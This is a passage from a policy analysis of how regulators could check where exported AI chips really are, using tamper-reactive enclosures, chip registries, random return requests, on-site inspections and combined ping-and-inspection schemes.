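Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, still relies on keys. Citing The Register, CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* reports that it collects each GPU's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs the data using the GPU's built-in identity and sends it to Nvidia. A decoy with a copied key could sign false data, though it would have to make up plausible temperatures and answer on time.

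### Enclosures that react to tampering

If chips continue to rely on keys, the manufacturer can make the keys harder to extract. A family of proposals called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees) adds a secure processor alongside the AI chip. According to Scher and Thiergart, this processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. The processor could sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

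For a location check, the enclosure would only need to erase the key. The smuggler could still sell a working chip but would have no key for a decoy, so the chip would miss its next check. Destroying the chip is a stronger deterrent, because the smuggler also loses the purchase price and the expected profit. But a false alarm would then destroy an honest owner's expensive chip. If only the key had been erased, the manufacturer could inspect the chip and install a new key.

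The enclosure has to surround both the key and the AI chip. If it protected only a separate processor that held the key, the owner could leave that processor in Johor Bahru and move the GPU to Shenzhen. The enclosure also has to detect an attack while the chip is unplugged, because a smuggler can take the chip to a workshop. It does not protect against a firmware flaw that lets someone copy the key without opening the enclosure.

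In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version of FlexHEG could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. The research was unfinished, and they listed FlexHEG among the mechanisms whose development needed to start early. If an enclosure is added to a chip already in use, the owner could have copied the chip's key beforehand. The chip would need a new key, created inside the enclosure, and the landmarks would have to stop accepting the old one.

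Enclosures also require trust from both sides. The regulator has to trust whoever makes and fits them, because a factory could defeat their purpose by leaving one unsealed or keeping a copy of the key. The buyer has to accept a sealed processor, probably designed to meet a foreign government's requirements, that may be able to read the chip's memory or cut its connections. A processor that only answered location checks would be easier to accept, and its design would be easier to inspect.

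### One identity in two places

A regulator can also look for signs that a chip is not where its replies come from. IAPS recommended combining timed checks with a central chip registry. If the registry shows a chip answering from Johor Bahru, and the same identity then appears on a network in China, at least one of those locations must be false.

This might work because buyers make mistakes. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* describes how the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 GPUs in October 2026 through monitoring pages that their operators had left public. The pages, which listed each GPU's model and unique identifier, had internet addresses that appeared to be in China. A regulator with a registry that included those identifiers could look up who was supposed to have the chips and whether the chips were still passing location checks elsewhere.

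Lava cautioned that the addresses don't prove where the hardware is, because a proxy or VPN could route traffic through China. It also cautioned that the finding doesn't establish a violation of export controls. A match would therefore be a reason to investigate. A careful buyer could also avoid a match by keeping the chip's identifiers off the public internet and never using an online attestation service.

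The registry would also need accurate records of where chips are supposed to be. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled AI chip. Avellar and Grunewald note that existing export records show cumulative shipments, not what a facility holds now, and that tracking re-exports would require help from foreign companies and governments.

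Export paperwork may be false from the start. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers with GPUs to China under documents that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations. A registry that copied such documents would record the wrong country. A timed check could expose the error if the seller had left no decoy in the listed country.

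### Asking for the chip back

Avellar and Grunewald propose a more direct test, in which BIS would choose serial numbers at random from the registry and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within, for example, 24 to 48 hours. Failure to deliver a chip would lead to further investigation or an inspection. A server with a copied key can answer landmarks for years, but its owner can't present it as the missing GPU.

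For a large shipment in which a fraction *q* of the chips is missing, the chance that *k* random requests include at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*.

| Share of chips missing | 1 request | 5 requests | 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

A few requests would expose a shell company that had shipped all its chips to Shenzhen, but would probably miss a large cloud company that had diverted 1 in 100.

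Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on honest owners would be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs, which found that operators physically replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare chip while it checked the original. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where smuggling risk is high, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

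The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but 48 hours may be too long. A flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours. If the buyer cooperated, a smuggler could bring one GPU back from Shenzhen and hand it to a courier in Johor Bahru the next day. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established shipping company, which would record where it collected the package but not where the chip had been before that. Asking for 20 chips at once would make this much harder, because the buyer would have to dismantle working servers and get 20 GPUs across the border and back.

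### What an inspector needs to check

An inspector can visit the data centre instead, but counting serial numbers isn't enough because dummy servers can carry them too, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the 2026 indictment describes the dummies as non-working replicas repackaged with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the three defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. These claims come from prosecutors and are not court findings.

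Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check visitors' and staff members' credentials against a list submitted in advance, look for tampered labels, and test whether the equipment works. They would use serial numbers as a quick screen, then have a powered-on chip sign an attestation, which a non-working replica like those described in the indictment couldn't do.

A smuggler with copied keys could install replica servers that would satisfy an inspector who only looked at them, while a decoy in the next room answered the landmarks. Even a live attestation might come from the wrong machine, because a server in the rack could forward the inspector's request to Shenzhen, as in Parno's cuckoo attack. The inspector should therefore disconnect the chosen server from every network before testing it, or use a trusted device beside it to time the replies.

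A disconnected server could still contain a small computer with the copied key. The inspector can rule this out by running a demanding AI workload that the small computer couldn't finish in a reasonable time. The owner could pass this test by installing a different working GPU and having the host sign with the copied key, but would then have to keep a real GPU on site for each diverted one that inspectors might choose.

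GPU fingerprinting would be more useful here than in a remote check. Nobody can relay the race to Shenzhen while the server is disconnected, so its 2.9-second duration doesn't matter. A match with the record made before sale would show that the GPU in the rack was the registered one, unless the owner had learned to simulate it. The fingerprint's stability over several years matters more here than precise timing.

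Video inspections cost less, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could use AI to generate a false live feed. They suggest using cameras that sign their footage and having auditors give staff unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Like a landmark's fresh challenge, an unpredictable instruction keeps the owner from recording the answer in advance. But video shows only what the equipment looks like, so the auditor would also need proof that the chips work.

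Visits can produce evidence that no location check would. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company. According to the US Commerce and Justice Departments, Commerce began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Officials later visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, and a criminal investigation followed in 2025. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

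TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also physically inspect equipment after it reaches customers, to complement Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirements or what penalties customers will face for breaking them.

### Dividing the work between pings and inspections

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found ping-based checks more cost-effective than physical inspections. It concluded that the most effective approach would probably be a ping-based system with a small number of inspections.

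Avellar and Grunewald also favour combining them. They estimate that timing checks would cost under $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. That is well above IAPS's 2024 estimate, but still cheap for a network that could check every connected chip. They consider on-site inspections effective but labour-intensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where another check finds something unusual.

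A good decoy with a copied key passes its pings, so a system that sends inspectors only after a failed ping would never send them to Johor Bahru. The regulator should therefore also inspect a random sample of the chips that pass.

Random inspections would also show the regulator how far to trust the pings. If inspectors chose 59 passing chips at random from the whole register and found them all genuine, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that decoys made up less than 5 per cent of the chips that passed. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 299 inspections. If inspectors began to find decoys, the regulator would have less reason to rely mainly on pings and would need to spend more on visits and return requests.
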